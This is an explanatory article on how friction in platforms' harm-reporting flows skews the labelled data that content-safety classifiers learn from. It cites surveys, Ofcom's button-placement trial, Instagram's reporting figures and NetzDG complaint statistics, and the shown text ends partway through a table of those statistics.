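# How friction in harm reporting biases the data that AI safety classifiers learn from

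## How does a user's report become training data?

Users of online platforms and AI services can report, or flag, content, accounts or AI outputs that they consider harmful. (The thumbs-down button in a chatbot is loosely similar.) A reviewer then looks at the reported content and decides whether it should stay up. Services keep these decisions, and engineers can later train software on them to find similar content before anyone reports it.

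A safety classifier is a model that scores content or conversations for harm. A service can use the score to block an item, rank it lower or send it for review. Engineers have usually built these models from examples, each with a label such as "harassment" or "no violation". The label records a judgement about the example, and the classifier learns to predict it. Training adjusts the model's internal settings until its predictions match the labels reasonably well. The model can then score messages that no human has looked at.

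Selection bias is the distortion that arises when labelled items differ systematically from unlabelled ones. If people readily report crude insults but rarely report slow manipulation, a classifier trained on their reports will be good at detecting insults and poor at detecting manipulation. Nobody could discover this gap by inspecting the training data, because the missing cases are not in it. Reporting takes effort, which varies by person and by type of harm, so the layout of an app's reporting screens can influence what the classifier later detects.

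### From the message to the training set

Suppose a woman on a dating app receives a threat in a private message. Unless the app scans messages, the company will learn of the threat only if she reports it. If the threat were in a public post, another reader could report it even if she didn't.

To submit a report, she must go through the reporting flow, the service's sequence of screens and choices. She must first find the report button, which services put in very different places. Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, contrast Reddit, which has a report button below each post and asks for one choice among 14 categories, with X, where the option is in a drop-down menu and leads to a series of questions. Pressing the button starts a report. The category step usually comes next, where she must say what kind of harm or rule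 violation is involved. A threat from a man she turned down could seem to fit under harassment, violence or sexual content, so she may guess, or she may close the app. The completion rate is the share of started reports that people submit.

In the European Union, she can also report illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which requires services to accept such reports. A report made this way is a legal notice rather than a report under the platform's own rules.

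Her report joins a queue, which companies review by priority rather than in order of arrival. According to Search Engine Journal, LinkedIn scores queued items with a set of models, moves the probably harmless ones back and settles about 10% of the queue automatically. Facebook has ranked items by virality, severity and likelihood of violation, as its product manager explained in 2020 (Kantor, in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*). A threat that only one person has read has no virality, so its rank would depend on its severity and likelihood of violation.

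Someone then reviews the report, if the reported content is available. *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I Have Sent?* (2023) notes that moderators on the encrypted messengers Signal and Matrix do not receive the content of a reported message. A report without text cannot be used to train a classifier on wording. Reports need review because users also report things they merely dislike; Kantor mentions posts about rival sports teams and spoilers for television shows. How common such reports are depends on the service. On Yahoo Answers, where human inspectors checked each complaint, *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that reported content very probably did break the rules.

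The reviewer's decision becomes the label. A rejected report can also end up in the training data as an example of "no violation", and if the reviewer was wrong about the threat, the classifier learns that similar threats are acceptable. Finally, engineers draw a sample from the stored labels. Some labels are no longer worth using because they record judgements made under old rules. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-as-Prompt* that companies often find it impractical to relabel old items after the rules change.

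The threat reaches the training set only if it survives every one of these steps, so its overall chance is a product:

P(in training set) = P(button found) × P(report started) × P(category chosen) × P(report submitted) × P(queued) × P(reviewed) × P(labelled as harmful) × P(sampled)

Each factor is the probability that an item passes that step, given that it passed all the earlier ones. The product of all the factors except the last is the item's labelling propensity, the probability that a harmful item is reported, confirmed and so recorded as harmful.

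Small differences in pass rates compound across the steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 1,000 open threats and 1,000 cases of quiet coercion, and that threats pass each of the eight steps 90% of the time and coercion 80% of the time. About 430 of the threats and 168 of the cases of coercion reach the training set. The classifier then trains on more than two and a half times as many threats, even though no single step looks especially unfair. If any step blocks every report of a harm, improving the other steps can't get that harm into the training set. This happens when the category step offers no option that fits and no "other".

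Losing reports biases the training set when some kinds of abuse lose a larger share of cases than others. If every kind lost the same share, the training set would be smaller but its composition would be right. So for each step in the flow, one needs to know how many people drop out, who they are, and what they were trying to report.

### What friction consists of

Friction is anything in the reporting flow that requires time, effort or knowledge, makes the user give up privacy, or causes distress. The most useful way to divide it comes from research on public services. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) separates the learning, compliance and psychological costs that citizens face in obtaining benefits they are entitled to. All three have counterparts in the dating app.

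Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a procedure exists, whether it applies to you and how to use it. Moynihan and colleagues cite surveys on the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American tax credit for low-paid workers, in which 43% of eligible people did not know of the programme and 33% wrongly believed they did not qualify. Reminders from the tax authority raised take-up by 41% among people who had not at first claimed. The woman with the threatening message has to know that the app accepts reports about private messages and that one threat is enough. Kantor concedes that people in areas with lower digital literacy may be less aware that they can report.

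Compliance costs are the work of filling in forms, supplying documents and answering follow-up questions. In a reporting flow, users go through screens, choose from menus, fill in text boxes and perhaps supply screenshots.

For benefit claimants, psychological costs include stigma, stress and a loss of autonomy. In one survey, 27% of people who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them said they would not apply, many because they did not want others to know. Someone reporting abuse has to reread the message, may fear that the sender will find out, and shows a private conversation to strangers. Designers cannot remove all of this cost. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) objects that relying on reports puts the burden on the most vulnerable people, and says that "no user interface design changes that fact."

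Moynihan and colleagues also explain why steps that look trivial to an administrator can have large effects. People give too much weight to immediate burdens relative to later benefits, they stick with the status quo, and too many options can leave them unable to choose. These effects may not be the same size in reporting as in welfare. A benefit claimant stands to gain money, whereas a person who reports a message often gains little for herself, which if anything suggests that smaller obstacles would deter her.

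A harsher word for some of this friction is "sludge". Martin, Delaney and Doyle trace the term to the behavioural public policy literature, particularly Sunstein's 2021 work, and treat it as closely related to administrative burden. Unlike a nudge, which steers people towards doing something, sludge wears them down until they stop. Ašmane and McNamee (2026), of the research group EU DisinfoLab, apply the word to the forms for legal notices. They cite the German non-profit HateAid, which counted 5 clicks to report illegal content as a breach of the platform's rules and at least 15 to report it as illegal. They believe platforms designed the longer route to make users give up or take the shorter one, which carries fewer legal duties for the company. The click count is good evidence of friction but weaker evidence of intent, because some of the length comes from Article 16's requirement for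 an "adequately substantiated" explanation. Moynihan and colleagues also note that burdens often serve legitimate purposes. The word "friction" doesn't imply a motive, and the motive makes no difference when tracing what happens to the data.

### Where else examples come from

User reports have never been the only source of training data. X's *DSA Transparency Report* also lists cases that its moderators have reviewed, random samples, and "various other samples" of content, but doesn't give the proportions.

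Another source of training data is content that existing detection tools have found. X uses trained models and simpler rules, such as keywords and patterns of behaviour, to send posts to reviewers, and it trains its abuse model on previously detected violations. This easily produces many positive examples, but they resemble what the tools could already find. A kind of abuse that users seldom reported in the early years may therefore stay rare in the training data long after the company has stopped depending on reports.

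Random samples avoid that problem but require much more labeling to find rare harms. Facebook uses them to estimate prevalence, the share of all content, or of all views, that is harmful. Kantor explains that Facebook draws a sample of the content people saw, sends it to reviewers across languages and regions, and counts the violations. For July to September 2020, the estimate was 10 to 11 views of hate speech in every 10,000. At that rate, a company would have to label roughly ten million randomly sampled views to collect 10,000 examples of hate speech. Random sampling is excellent for measuring prevalence but close to unworkable as a main source of examples of rare harms, which is a large part of why engineers turn to reports.

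Paid annotators follow written guidelines and can label content from any source. Their labels cost money and are also noisy. Palla and colleagues note that annotators disagree about particular items, and the disagreement passes into the dataset. Annotators label items that someone else has chosen, so annotation alone cannot correct a skewed selection.

Developers can train or test classifiers on synthetic data, which is text that a language model writes on request, without anyone having to be harmed or file a report. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) tested moderation models on a synthetic set named GPT HateCheck and on a collection drawn from ten human-labelled datasets. However, somebody has to think of a harm before asking a model to write examples of it, and reports are one way companies learn of harms that nobody had thought of.

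### What companies have said about their use of reports

The clearest accounts are old ones, such as LinkedIn's 2020 description of its detector for harassment in private messages, which Social Media Today summarised. The detector combined three models. A behaviour model scored the sender, and LinkedIn trained it on members it had confirmed as harassers after someone reported them. A message model scored the text, and was trained on messages that recipients had reported and reviewers had confirmed as harassment. An interaction model scored the exchange between the two people, using signals such as how often each replied, and was trained on conversations that had ended in harassment. All three therefore depended on someone completing a report. When the system detected likely harassment, it hid the message and let the recipient open it or report it. This helps the recipient, but it also makes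 reporting easiest for the kinds of harassment that the system has already learned to detect.

Tinder did something similar in 2021 with a prompt that asks senders to reconsider an offensive message. Match Group's *Tinder Introduces Are You Sure?* (2021) says the AI behind it "was built based on what members have reported in the past", and Axios' *Tinder tries to curb offensive messages* (2021) gives the same account. Neither source says whether reviewers confirmed the reports before training.

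A classifier can also use reports as inputs instead of labels. *A Hub-and-Spoke Model for Content-Moderation-at-Scale on an Information-Sharing Platform* (2020) describes a small system that makes a new prediction each time someone flags a message. The planned inputs include the identities of the people who flagged it. Only a decision by the editorial team creates a new training example. This protects the labels from users' mistakes, but the model receives no data about a message that nobody flags.

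In 2016, Facebook's moderation relied mainly on user reports, according to *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* by Rosen, the company's vice-president for integrity. Facebook tracks the shift away from user reports with its proactive rate, the share of removed content that it found before any user reported it. For hate speech, the rate rose quickly, from 23.6% in the last quarter of 2017 to about 95% in late 2020, and later exceeded 97%. The rate does not measure the share of all hate speech that Facebook catches because, as Rosen stresses, it leaves out whatever the company missed.

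The figure also doesn't describe the training data. Kantor writes that prioritising the queue left reviewers more time for training the automated systems, so human decisions did feed the classifiers, but neither he nor Rosen says what share of the training examples came from user reports. When Facebook was building its first hate speech detectors, it found more than three-quarters of the hate speech it removed through reports. Reports therefore probably shaped those early models heavily, and later models indirectly through the content the early models found, but Meta has not published the data needed to check this.

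### Classifiers that read a written policy

Since then, classifiers that don't need a set of examples for each rule have come into use. Palla and colleagues at Spotify call this approach "policy-as-prompt". In the older pipeline, a company turns its policy into guidelines, annotators apply them to thousands of items, and a model learns from their labels. In the newer one, the company gives a large language model the policy text and an item, and asks whether the item breaks the policy. When the policy changes, the company updates the classifier by editing that text.

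In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models of this type, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that each takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. They differ from safety models such as LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma, which have fixed definitions of unsafe content and which OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls "prebaked". With the new models, a dating app could write a paragraph about threats after rejection and apply it the same day, even if it had no user reports.

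This approach partly avoids reporting bias for new or rare harms, but labelled examples still matter in several ways. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool from which these models derive, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The task is hard for all of these models. On an internal test that counted an answer as correct only if the model was right under every policy supplied, the larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

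The older classifiers also remain in use because having a model read the policy afresh for every item would take too much computing time across a whole platform. In domains such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only what they select to the model that reads the policy. These classifiers resemble the models in its public Moderation API, which OpenAI builds from thousands of safe and unsafe examples curated by hand. If a harm is missing from those examples, the small classifier may not select it, and the larger model then never receives it. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a video-moderation system with the same two stages. That system still relies on a small amount of human-annotated data, and the paper acknowledges that the router, which decides what goes to the large model, can cause missed detections.

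A company also has to check whether the model applies the policy as its writers intended, and small changes in wording or layout can alter the model's verdicts. Palla and colleagues note that such checks often compare the model's decisions with human labels. If the labelled test items come from confirmed reports, harms that people don't report will be missing from the test too, and the model will appear to perform better than it does.

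The larger change at Meta in 2026 has been in who reviews content. In March the company announced more advanced AI for content enforcement (Meta (2026)), built on large language models according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson (2026)) reported that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The Financial Times, as relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), gave 90% as a possible cut in human review for only some types of content, so Hutchinson's headline overstates the change. In the dating-app example, a model would replace the reviewer and the woman's part of the chain would be unchanged. Any resulting label would record how the model applied the rules.

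Accounts differ on whether that reading is better. In Meta's tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more actual violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English. Both could be true, since average results can improve while those in smaller languages get worse.

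So the classifiers of 2025 and 2026 probably depend on reports less than LinkedIn's did in 2020, but nobody outside the companies can say how much less. OpenAI's account of gpt-oss-safeguard does not mention user reports, and X's list of sources has no percentages. The risk assessments that the DSA requires of very large platforms have not supplied this kind of detail either. They run to more than 100 pages each, but the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026) found them too vague to answer central questions about the platforms' effects on fundamental rights.

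## How much harm is reported, and who reports it?

Published estimates of how often people report harm run from 1% to 74%. A company can count the reports it receives, but not the times somebody saw something harmful and didn't report it, so most estimates come from surveys. The surveys ask different people about different things over different periods, which probably explains most of the spread.

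### Instagram's 1%

The lowest figure comes from Instagram. In June and July 2021 the company asked a random sample of its users about bad experiences in the past seven days. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), puts the sample at almost 240,000. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant on Instagram, sent the main result to Mark Zuckerberg that October in an email titled *Gap in our understanding of harm and bad experiences* (2021). He wrote that 51% of users had had a bad or harmful experience in the past week, that 1% of those people reported it, and that 2% of the reports led Instagram to take the content down. For every million users, that is 510,000 people with a bad experience, 5,100 reports and about 100 removals.

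The 51% is a reliable record of what users answered. Instagram (2024) gives the figure as 51.6% and explains the method in slides that later became a court exhibit. Researchers asked each person about five issues chosen at random from a list of 22. The list includes harms such as bullying, hate and unwanted sexual advances, but also annoyances such as too many ads, an app that crashes, and posts that too few people see. Nobody uses the report button to complain about a crash, so the 1% understates how often people report the harms the button is for.

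The understatement is probably too small to change the overall conclusion. CCDH reports that 25.3% of users in the same survey said they had seen hate in the past week. Even if all 5,100 reports in the example above had been about hate, only about 2% of the people who saw it would have reported it.

The 1% and the 2% have weaker support than the 51%, because Béjar's email doesn't explain how the company measured them. In his notes to *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, he says he checked the email with several colleagues before sending it. He repeated the figures to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023). He is not a neutral source, since in August 2026 he was a central witness for the states that took Meta to trial over child safety (NPR, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026). Meta rejects the states' claims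 (Ortutay, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*, 2026).

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition quoted in Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). If users overstate their bad experiences, the true reporting rate is higher than 1%. The researchers guarded against one kind of overstatement by offering the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago", so that people with an older grievance would not count it as recent. The 1% is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

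Another figure in the email falls by almost half when the denominator is corrected. Béjar told Zuckerberg that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in the past week, but that was the share among those who said they'd had some bad experience. The corrected figure for all users of that age was 13%, or 24.4% of the 54.1% who had had a bad experience.

People also report content that breaks no rule, so the low removal rate doesn't mean that reviewers got the other 98% of reports wrong. Béjar's own example was a comment telling his 16-year-old daughter, who had posted about cars, to get back to the kitchen. The comment upset her badly, but he wrote that it was far from breaking Instagram's rules. He also testified that well over 90% of the issues people reported on Facebook before 2015 broke no rule.

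Multiplying the two rates gives 0.02%. This is a reasonable rough guess at the labelling propensity if users decide what counts as harmful. Under Instagram's rules the propensity must be higher, because reviewers would not have confirmed much of what users complained about. If a company keeps rejected reports, such as the one about the kitchen comment, as examples of "no violation", it will also collect far more of these than of confirmed harassment.

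The most common response in Instagram's survey was to block or mute the account, followed by closing the app. These responses may solve the user's immediate problem, but reviewers don't learn from them what was wrong with the message.

### Why other surveys find higher rates

Two more recent surveys give much higher numbers. *Understanding & improving how children report online harm* (2025), by the British online safety charity Internet Matters, surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17. Of these, 71% had come across harm online, and 36% of that group had reported it to the platform. For *Between Click and Consequence*, researchers working with Das NETTZ, a German organisation against online hate, surveyed 2,040 social media users aged 18 to 69 in July 2025, and 45% said they had reported problematic content at some point. The table also includes two earlier German surveys that Das NETTZ cites.

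| Source | Group | Period | Share who reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Béjar | Instagram users with a bad experience | One week | 1% |
| Internet Matters | UK children who had met harm | Ever | 36% |
| Das NETTZ | German social media users | Ever | 45% |
| 2024 survey on online hate, cited by Das NETTZ | All respondents | Ever | 34% |
| The same survey | People personally affected by online hate | Ever | 74% |
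| 2024 survey on insults, cited by Das NETTZ | Targets of online insults | Ever | 54% (to a platform or a public authority) |

The period makes an enormous difference. Suppose that a person reports each bad experience with probability *p*, independently of the others, and has *n* of them. The chance that she has ever reported one is then

P(ever reported) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, someone who has had sixty bad experiences has a 45% chance of having reported at least one. A person who had one in about half of all weeks, the rate in Instagram's survey, would reach sixty in a little over two years. Instagram's 1% and the German 45% could therefore describe the same behaviour. Some people report often and many never do, whereas the formula assumes that everyone reports at the same rate, so the real lifetime figure would be lower for any given average. Still, asking people whether they have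 ever reported something shows very little about how often they report a particular incident.

Even the weekly rate measures reporting per person rather than per incident. CCDH notes that users who encountered hate speech, self-harm content or unwanted advances did so three or four times that week on average. If one in a hundred of these users files one report, the group reports roughly 0.3% of the incidents it encounters.

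For a training set, it matters whether at least one person reports the item. The same formula gives the chance of this if *n* is the number of people who see the item and find it harmful. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it, a public post seen by 300 such people has a 95% chance of at least one report, while a private message with one recipient has a 1% chance. The real gap is probably smaller. *Bystanders and Reporters* (Quint et al., 2026) cites evidence that people on large platforms feel less obliged to act because they expect someone else to. But low individual reporting rates clearly do much more damage to the data on private abuse than to the data on popular posts.

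Reporting rates also vary by type of harm. In the Internet Matters survey, 59% of children who had been sexually harassed by other children had reported it, as had 56% of those who had encountered scams. The figure was 38% for hate speech, 23% for misinformation, 18% for unrealistic body images and 17% for nude or semi-nude images of another child. Only 709 children had encountered any harm, so some of these percentages must be based on small groups, and the exact ranking is unreliable.

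Children bullied by strangers were more likely to have reported it (55%) than children bullied by people they knew (31%). A 15-year-old girl in the charity's focus group suggested this was because the person you report might be from your school and might find out. Bullying between classmates probably relies more on nicknames and shared history than abuse from strangers does. A classifier trained on these reports would have too few examples of bullying by classmates.

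### Who reports

Most surveys rely on people's memory of having reported something. Quint, Theocharis, Kosmidis and Roberts instead surveyed people who had just filed a report with REspect!, a German portal that passes potentially criminal content to the police. REspect! was also Germany's first "trusted flagger" under the DSA, an organisation whose reports platforms must prioritise. Between May 2024 and July 2025 the researchers collected 699 usable responses. They discarded another 156 as inauthentic, because a wave of attacks on the portal had also targeted the survey link. For comparison they used 1,353 people whom a polling firm had recruited by quota to approximate the German population.

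Of the verified reporters, 54% were men, 39% were women, and 7% chose another category or preferred not to say. They were better educated than the general population, with 45% holding at least a bachelor's degree. They were also very active politically. In the past year, 84% had signed a petition and half had attended a protest. Most placed themselves well to the left, while the comparison group clustered around the centre. When asked to weigh free speech against protection from harm, the reporters leaned further towards protection than the general public did.

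Das NETTZ used a logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic was linked to past reporting, holding the others constant. As in Quint et al., better-educated and left-leaning people were more likely to have reported something. People who feared that problematic content would damage society were also more likely to have done so. Unlike Quint et al., Das NETTZ found that younger people were more likely to have reported something and that sex made no difference. Migration background made no difference either.

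The disagreement over age is small. Quint et al. describe reporters as older, but the reporters' average age was 47, against 46 in the comparison survey. The difference by sex may arise simply because the portal attracts more men. Only about 5% of Germans have reported anything through a third-party organisation, and they are unlikely to be typical of people who report content in an app. Other evidence on sex is mixed, so there is no good basis for assuming a general difference. Internet Matters found that girls and boys report at similar rates, but girls report more according to slides from Facebook's earlier work with Yale University on 13- and 14-year-olds, released together with *Gap in our understanding of harm and bad experiences*.

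The political skew is better supported, since it appears in both German studies, but its size is uncertain. Only 5% to 11% of the people who used REspect! in a given month answered the survey, and they were probably the most committed users. The two groups also answered slightly different questions, with reporters placing themselves between "liberal" and "conservative" and the comparison group between "left" and "right".

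These profiles alone do not show that the data is biased. People may report more because they are more willing to report any given incident, or because they encounter more incidents. Only a difference in willingness would distort the sample. If left-leaning users reported more only because they received more abuse, their reports would reflect the abuse that occurred. The verified reporters had encountered far more hostility than the general public, and over half said that someone had physically threatened them online. Neither German study counted the incidents that people saw but did not report, so neither can separate the two explanations.

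The charity Internet Matters classed children as vulnerable if they had special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help. These children were only slightly more likely than others to have encountered harm (75% against 70%). Among the children who had encountered it, 54% of the vulnerable group had reported it, compared with 33% of the rest. This suggests that vulnerable children are more ready to report, although they may also have encountered harm more often or in worse forms. It also runs against the natural assumption that people with the most to cope with will be the first to give up on a form.

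Some people file far more reports than others, so they contribute more to a training set made up of reports. Quint et al. found that a small group of frequent users made a disproportionate share of the submissions to REspect!, and that this group was more politically uniform than the other users. If platforms have similar groups, the reports they receive will be more skewed than the population of people who file them.

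### Why people report, and why they don't

For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 social media users who had flagged something within the past month. They prioritised people from marginalised groups, who tend to see more abuse, so the interviews are better evidence of why people flag than of how common each motive is. Participants mostly relied on their own sense of right and wrong. Few had consulted the platform's rules, and participants used the categories on the form to express a judgement they had already made. More than half believed that every user has a duty to report, and one compared reporting to picking up plastic bottles in the street. Participants often flagged posts to protect other people, and used blocking more to protect themselves.

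Some users had flagged posts because friends asked them to. Most said they would look at the post and decide for themselves, but one admitted that he "might flag the post without even checking it". Several reports of the same post are therefore not always independent judgments that it is harmful.

The German reporters gave similar motives. When Quint et al. asked why they reported content in general, 35% cited civic duty and 19% a specific cause, while relatively few cited personal experience. Some 39% had reported content aimed at groups they didn't belong to, and 18% had reported attacks on themselves. In the table above, though, people affected by hate report it at more than twice the general rate, and the children in the Internet Matters focus group said they were more likely to report something that affected them, their friends or their family. Both patterns can hold if bystanders greatly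 outnumber targets, because bystanders can then send most of the reports even though each one is less likely to act. Abuse in a private message has no bystanders to report it out of civic duty.

Das NETTZ also asked why people had not reported content in the past, and respondents could give several reasons:

| Reason for not reporting | Share |
|---|---|
| Reporting to the platform is pointless | 36% |
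| No personal interest in the content | 32% |
| Never came across problematic content | 28% |
| Found no suitable reporting channel | 26% |
| No time | 19% |
| Bad experiences with reporting systems | 19% |
| Unsure about the consequences of reporting | 18% |
| Fear of emotional strain | 13% |

Several of these reasons are forms of friction, such as finding no channel, having no time and fearing emotional strain. The 28% who had never seen anything to report lower the other figures. If none of that 28% gave a second reason, half of the remaining respondents thought reporting was pointless. The 13% figure for emotional strain averages over people who had seen anything from spam to threats, so it doesn't show how much strain matters for the worst material.

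Survey results also depend on who is asked. Of the children in the Internet Matters survey who had reported something, 83% found the process easy. Among all the children surveyed, 54% agreed that the process was clear and in language they could understand, and 35% said there were too many steps. The first group excludes anyone who gave up halfway, so a company that asks only successful reporters about its form will overestimate how easy it is to use.

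The most common reason for not reporting, that it is pointless, is separate from friction but makes friction matter more. Someone who expects the platform to do nothing may not bother with the first screen of a form they might otherwise complete. The belief has some basis. Das NETTZ cites a test in which HateAid reported 151 items as illegal and the platforms removed 44% of them, rising to 54% after appeals.

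Disappointment also changes what people report. Several people Zhang and colleagues interviewed had stopped flagging everything they objected to and flagged only what they thought the platform would act on. One woman saw a post claiming that a sexual assault victim was lying. She thought it should come down but didn't flag it, because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. If many users do the same, reports will increasingly consist of what the platform already removes. Reviewers will then see fewer borderline cases, which could help in training classifiers and deciding where the rules should draw the line.

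## How much do the position of the button and the number of steps matter?

People who think reporting is worthwhile still have to find the button. In the best experiment on this question, moving the button into view tripled the share of people who reported a harmful video, and adding a prompt raised the share to eleven times the original level. The evidence on the number of steps is weaker because it comes from real platforms that differ in many other ways.

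### Ofcom's trial

The research firm Kantar Public ran a randomised trial for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to test whether the design of a reporting flow affects how many reports people send and how accurate those reports are (Ratajczak, Yang and colleagues, 2022, *Ofcom online trials*). The participants were 2,400 UK adults aged 18 to 69 who had used a video platform in the past year. They belonged to a survey panel and earned points that they could exchange for goods. Over three weeks in January 2022, each participant used one of four versions of an invented video app, chosen at random, with about 600 people per version.

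Participants first saw a labelled screenshot of their version and practised on a harmless video. They then watched six videos in random order, and could like, dislike, comment on, share, report or skip each one. Three were neutral: a recipe for matcha pancakes, a rocket booster landing and an item on celebrity break-ups. The other three were legal but potentially harmful. One spread misinformation about Covid-19 vaccines, one showed a fight on the London Underground after a man racially harassed a woman, and one was a homophobic clip of a cleric.

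In the "menu" version, the report option appeared only after someone clicked the three dots below the video, as on many platforms. The "flag" version put a flag icon beside the like and share buttons. The "prompt" version had the same flag, and when someone pressed the dislike or comment button, a pop-up asked whether they also wanted to report the video. The "short list" version had the flag and the prompt, plus a shorter list of reasons for reporting under simpler headings.

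| Version | Reported at least one harmful video | Reports of neutral videos | Correctly reported a follow-up video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | 2% | 2 | 12% |
| Flag | 6% | 2 | 19% |
| Prompt | 22% | 2 | 22% |
| Short list | 21% | 12 | 48% |

The flag, prompt and short list versions all produced significantly more reports of harmful videos than the menu did, and the prompt version produced clearly more than the flag alone. Shortening the list made no detectable difference to the number of reports. Ratajczak and colleagues report that the flag cut the odds of not reporting by 79%. That figure is correct but makes the effect sound larger than it is, since 94% of the people who had the flag still reported nothing.

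The prompt probably worked so well because many participants were already disliking the harmful videos (between 23% and 27% for each video). With the menu or the flag, a dislike led to nothing further. The prompt let these people report as soon as they reacted, without having to look for anything. Counting every report, participants reported about 4% of the harmful videos they were shown when they had only the flag, and about 12% when they also had the prompt. If the prompt appeared for about a quarter of these videos, roughly one prompt in three produced a report that would not otherwise have been made. The true figure is probably lower, because comments also triggered the prompt.

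Afterwards, most participants agreed that they would report potentially harmful videos in future. But in every version, more than three-quarters of them had just seen three such videos and reported none. Some presumably didn't think these particular videos were harmful. The gap between what participants said and what they did is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people what they would do.

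Almost nobody gave up on a report after starting it. Three of the versions had no unfinished reports of harmful videos, and the short list version had five. So nearly all the difference between the versions arose before people first clicked the report option. Kantar did not test a long form, so the trial doesn't show that long forms are harmless. The trial also can't fully separate the effect of the button's position from the effect of the number of steps, because the flag version changed both. It moved the button, and it removed a step by taking people straight to the list of reasons.

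### What the shorter list improved

After the six videos, the researchers showed everyone another one, of children fighting, and asked them to report it. Ratajczak and colleagues published the coefficients of a statistical model for this task rather than the shares of people who got it right. The shares in the table come from converting those coefficients with the standard formula for a logistic regression:

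P(correct report) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For the menu version, x is the model's baseline of −2.02, which gives 12%. The short list version's coefficient of 1.94 raises x to −0.08, which gives 48%.

The 12% reflects both whether people sent a report and whether they chose an acceptable category, because participants could skip the task and the analysis counted only people who submitted an accurate report as successes. It does not mean that 88% of reports had the wrong category. The flag and prompt versions still used the unsimplified list, so they probably did better than the menu because more people found the form. The prompt and short list versions differed only in the list, so the difference between 22% and 48% is the effect of simplifying it.

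Part of that improvement comes from having fewer categories to choose from. A person guessing at random would pick the one correct category 8% of the time from twelve options and 25% of the time from four. Broad categories also have fewer boundaries where people can choose the wrong side. But a broad category gives the reviewer less information, so the rise from 22% to 48% overstates how much more useful the reports became.

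When people watched the feed normally, the short list version produced more accurate reports than the menu or the flag alone, but it was not reliably more accurate than the prompt version. The short list's advantage over the prompt appeared when the researchers asked everyone to report the same video.

Ratajczak and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the reports of neutral videos because there were so few. The 12 in the short list version might reflect careless reporting or chance. Even if the increase is real, those 12 were only about 5% of all reports in that version.

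### Would the effects carry over to a real app?

The effects could easily be larger or smaller outside the trial. Participants knew they were in a study, and a consent screen had warned them that some videos might show violence, extreme views or harmful content. This may have made them more alert than someone scrolling through a feed. They had also just practised using the app. On a real platform, many people don't know where the report option is, so hiding the button may lose a larger share of potential reports than it did in the trial.

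But the effect of the prompt could fade. Participants used the app for one short session, typically spending 13 to 26 seconds on each video. A user who sees the same pop-up after every dislike for a year may learn to close it without reading.

Kantar left out the most harmful material, such as videos of self-harm or suicide, for ethical reasons, and tested only videos addressed to a general audience. No participant had to report a threat against themselves or worry that the sender would find out. The results are therefore good evidence about how bystanders report moderately harmful public videos, but much weaker evidence about how people report their own abuse.

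Kantar considered analysing whether reporting depended on the topic of the video, but the published results give only totals across the three harmful videos. A breakdown by type of harm is the most important missing result for training data. If the flag and the prompt mostly increased reports of the fight video, for example, a training set built from those reports would become less balanced as it grew.

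However, a more visible button should reduce one imbalance in the data, because it should add proportionally more examples of private abuse than of popular public posts. Someone is likely to report a popular harmful post even if each viewer rarely does, but a private message has only one recipient who can report it. With the menu, participants reported about 2% of the harmful videos they were shown, compared with 12% with the prompt. If the same rates applied to all content, switching from the menu to the prompt would make a report of a private message six times as likely but would barely change the chance that someone reports a popular post. The trial did not test private messages, so the sixfold increase is only an illustration.

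### Germany's legal complaint forms

Platforms have given users very different ways to report illegal content, and the starkest comparison comes from the German Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). The law, which took full effect in January 2018, required large social networks to give users a way to complain about content that broke certain German laws and to publish figures on those complaints twice a year.

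Wagner, Rozgonyi and colleagues (2020), in *Regulating transparency?*, compared how Facebook and Twitter designed their reporting mechanisms and what numbers the two companies then published. Twitter offered the legal complaint within its ordinary reporting flow. Facebook (2018) had a separate NetzDG form alongside its other reporting channels. The figures for the first six months come from a table by the Berlin research institute HIIG:

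| Platform | Items reported, January to June 2018 | Reports that led to action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21.2% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 10.8% |
| YouTube | About 215,000 | 58,297 | 27.1% |
| Google+ | 2,769 | 1,277 | 46.1% |

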